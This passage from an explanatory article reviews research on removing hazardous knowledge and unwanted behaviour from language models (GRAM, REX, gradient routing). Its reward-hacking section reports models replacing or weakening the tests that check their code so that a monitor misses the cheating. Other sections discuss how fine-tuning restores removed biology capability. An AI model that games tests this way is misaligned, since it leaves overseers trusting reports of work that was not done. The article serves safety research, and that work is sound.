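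Adding several adapters at once usually made the model worse at each subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though they were never all on in the same training batch. With four modules, a developer can switch each one on or off independently to get 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model.

GRAM also removed more than filtering or adapters did in another experiment, where Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. On unlabelled batches, GRAM turned on and trained the core and every module, while filtering and adapters treated unlabelled texts as general data. With the restricted modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects (the fraction of ordinary training that gives the same loss) was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. A lower ratio means that more of the capability was removed.

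Absorption would explain this result, but Roland and colleagues present it only as a possible explanation. Even 0.60 means that a good deal of ability remains, although some of it comes from general text.

### GRAM at larger sizes

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size. At every size, GRAM stayed close to a filtered model that kept general knowledge and virology. As size increased, the GRAM and filtered models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the other three subjects.

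A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more about specific subjects, such as nuclear physics, that they can't learn from web pages. The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion didn't fit the pattern of the other results, which they attribute to their choice of settings.

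Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with size, but the test became weaker as the models grew. It always retrained the model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. At 800 million parameters, this was a little over 1% of the original training text on the subject. If that text grew in proportion to the model, the test used about a fifth of the original amount at 50 million parameters and 0.2% at 5 billion. Shilov and colleagues instead retrained until the ability had fully returned.

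Half a million tokens may be a realistic amount for an attacker with limited data. A better-equipped attacker would recover more of the capability, and Roland and colleagues expect such an attacker to recover part of it even from filtered models. Their experiments don't show how much more that attacker would recover from a GRAM model than from a filtered model of the same size.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

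SGTM and GRAM require a developer to decide what to make removable before training. Jin and colleagues try to make capabilities removable after pretraining, in mixture-of-experts models, with a method called REX (Relocating into Removable Experts).

They count how often the router selects each expert for hazardous texts and for general texts. In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts. They keep the original experts but scale them down, for example by half for biology in the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

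A round of training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. Hazardous texts update only the copies and the router, while general texts update only the original experts and the router, which cannot select the copies for those texts. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere. This is meant to make the originals gradually lose their hazardous knowledge, because nothing in their training requires it.

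In the biology experiment on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues kept the copied experts fixed during this training, so the hazardous texts changed only the router. "Relocation" here meant copying experts, weakening the originals and redirecting tokens.

After the training, they delete the copies, a step they call excision, and apply RMU to experts in a few early layers to clean up what is left. These are the scores for Qwen3.5, in per cent:

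| Stage | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After relocation, copies in place | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| After excision | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| After excision and RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| RMU only, with the same settings | 41.6 | 81.8 |

After excision alone, the model kept about two thirds of its margin above chance. RMU then lowered the score by 30.5 points, out of a total drop of 50.8. The same RMU step lowered the original model's score to 41.6%, so adding relocation and excision made the final score 9.2 points lower than RMU alone did. Relocation and excision also reduced accuracy in the ten MMLU subjects closest to biology and health from 86.9% to 66.9%, a drop that a medical student using the public model would notice.

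Jin and colleagues used another model, Intern-S2, to check whether deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect. Its biology score was 79.4% after relocation. Deleting the copies lowered the score to 64.3%, while deleting eight random original experts from each layer left it at 78.9% on average over five attempts. The MMLU score was almost the same after either deletion, at 82.3% and 82.4%.

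The control shows that losing eight experts is not harmful in itself, but it is a weak test. After relocation, the copies received 65–76% of the routing weight on biology texts in the three models tested. Eight random experts out of 256 would have received only about 1%, so removing them could hardly have mattered. A more informative control would delete the original experts used most on biology texts.

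Putting the copies back after the RMU step raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which is the clearest sign that the copies matter. Jin and colleagues conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the copies. Another explanation is that the copies let biology tokens bypass the experts that RMU disrupted. Some of the knowledge could then still be in the attention blocks and remaining experts, much as knowledge survived in the experts that Zhu and colleagues' unlearned models had stopped using.

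### Two orders of fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers. The result depended heavily on when they deleted the copies.

A developer who still has the copies can put them back, fine-tune the full model and delete them again just before release. During fine-tuning, the router sends tokens related to biology to the copies, so deleting them removes much of what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies and can only train what is left.

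The share of the removal that survives fine-tuning is

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

If a developer fine-tunes the full model and then deletes the copies, this is (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4), or about 80%. The table compares it with the downstream user's case and with the best version of ordinary RMU, which Jin and colleagues tuned separately:

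| Procedure | WMDP biology before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the full model, then delete the copies | 32.4 | 42.8 | 80% |
| Delete the copies, then fine-tune | 32.4 | 63.0 | 40% |
| RMU without relocation | 44.1 | 78.3 | 13% |

The paper bases its main claim, that REX is the only method whose removal of a capability survives fine-tuning, on the 42.8% figure. That figure matters to a company that wants to improve its model before release, but 63.0% is the relevant figure for an open-weight model that strangers will fine-tune.

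The downstream user's result was almost exactly the 62.9% that the model scored after excision and before RMU. In Intern-S2, the two figures were also nearly equal, at 64.6% and 64.3%. In these two models, general fine-tuning seems to have undone all of RMU's effect and none of excision's. In Gemma 4, the third model, the score after fine-tuning was 55.7%, well below the 70.2% after excision alone, so some of RMU's effect survived.

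REX therefore seems to achieve a modest removal that general fine-tuning does not reverse, plus a much larger one that is mostly temporary. Even the modest removal has not been seriously tested, because Jin and colleagues excluded the life sciences from their fine-tuning data and report no fine-tuning on hazardous texts in the paper or its appendices. An attacker would use such texts and would probably recover more than 63%. The study also has no data-filtered model, because none exists for these large pretrained systems, so nobody knows how quickly a Qwen3.5 that had never read the hazardous material would learn it.

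### Cutting out unwanted behaviour

Gradient routing can also separate a disposition from the rest of a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Models often learn to earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. A developer can use a monitor to catch and penalise reward hacking, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

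Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to choose which neurons learn from an answer, rather than to set the reward. They freeze a pretrained model and add two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flags an answer, only the set they will delete learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both sets learn. They also train the set they will keep by itself, on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that the model still works after the deletion.

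Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles for which the model returned both a program and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or solving an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When they penalised the answers it flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

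With gradient routing, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the second set of neurons. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate after the deletion was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead trained both sets on every answer and then deleted the second set, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers. The benefit therefore came from the routing and not only from deleting neurons or the extra tasks.

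The types of cheating that the monitor missed did not rise above their original low rates, as absorption would predict. In a simpler experiment in 2024, Cloud and colleagues had trained an agent to reach either of two kinds of square on a small grid. They could steer it towards the right kind by disabling one module, even when they could check only 1% of the squares.

These results concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A Qwen3-8B that no longer replaces the test can presumably still write one that always passes, and a prompt or a little further training might bring the cheating back. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models writing code and sometimes cheating, and tested it with prompts designed to make it cheat. After the deletion, it never cheated under those prompts, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained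 on perfectly filtered recordings.

### Use in deployed models

None of these papers reports that a company has deployed a model with a capability cut out in this way. A company could do so without publishing it, but the research is still at an early stage. The largest SGTM model had 254 million parameters and the largest GRAM model had 5 billion. Ward and colleagues worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they added removable neurons to existing models instead of training new ones. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that already filter their pretraining data.

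Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would take considerable engineering work and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. They also do not know whether the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant would preserve or weaken the separation between the core and its modules. That training usually updates the whole network on examples that mix many subjects. REX is the only one of these methods whose designers have put it through such training, and it kept most of its effect on Qwen3.5 only because the removable experts were present during it.
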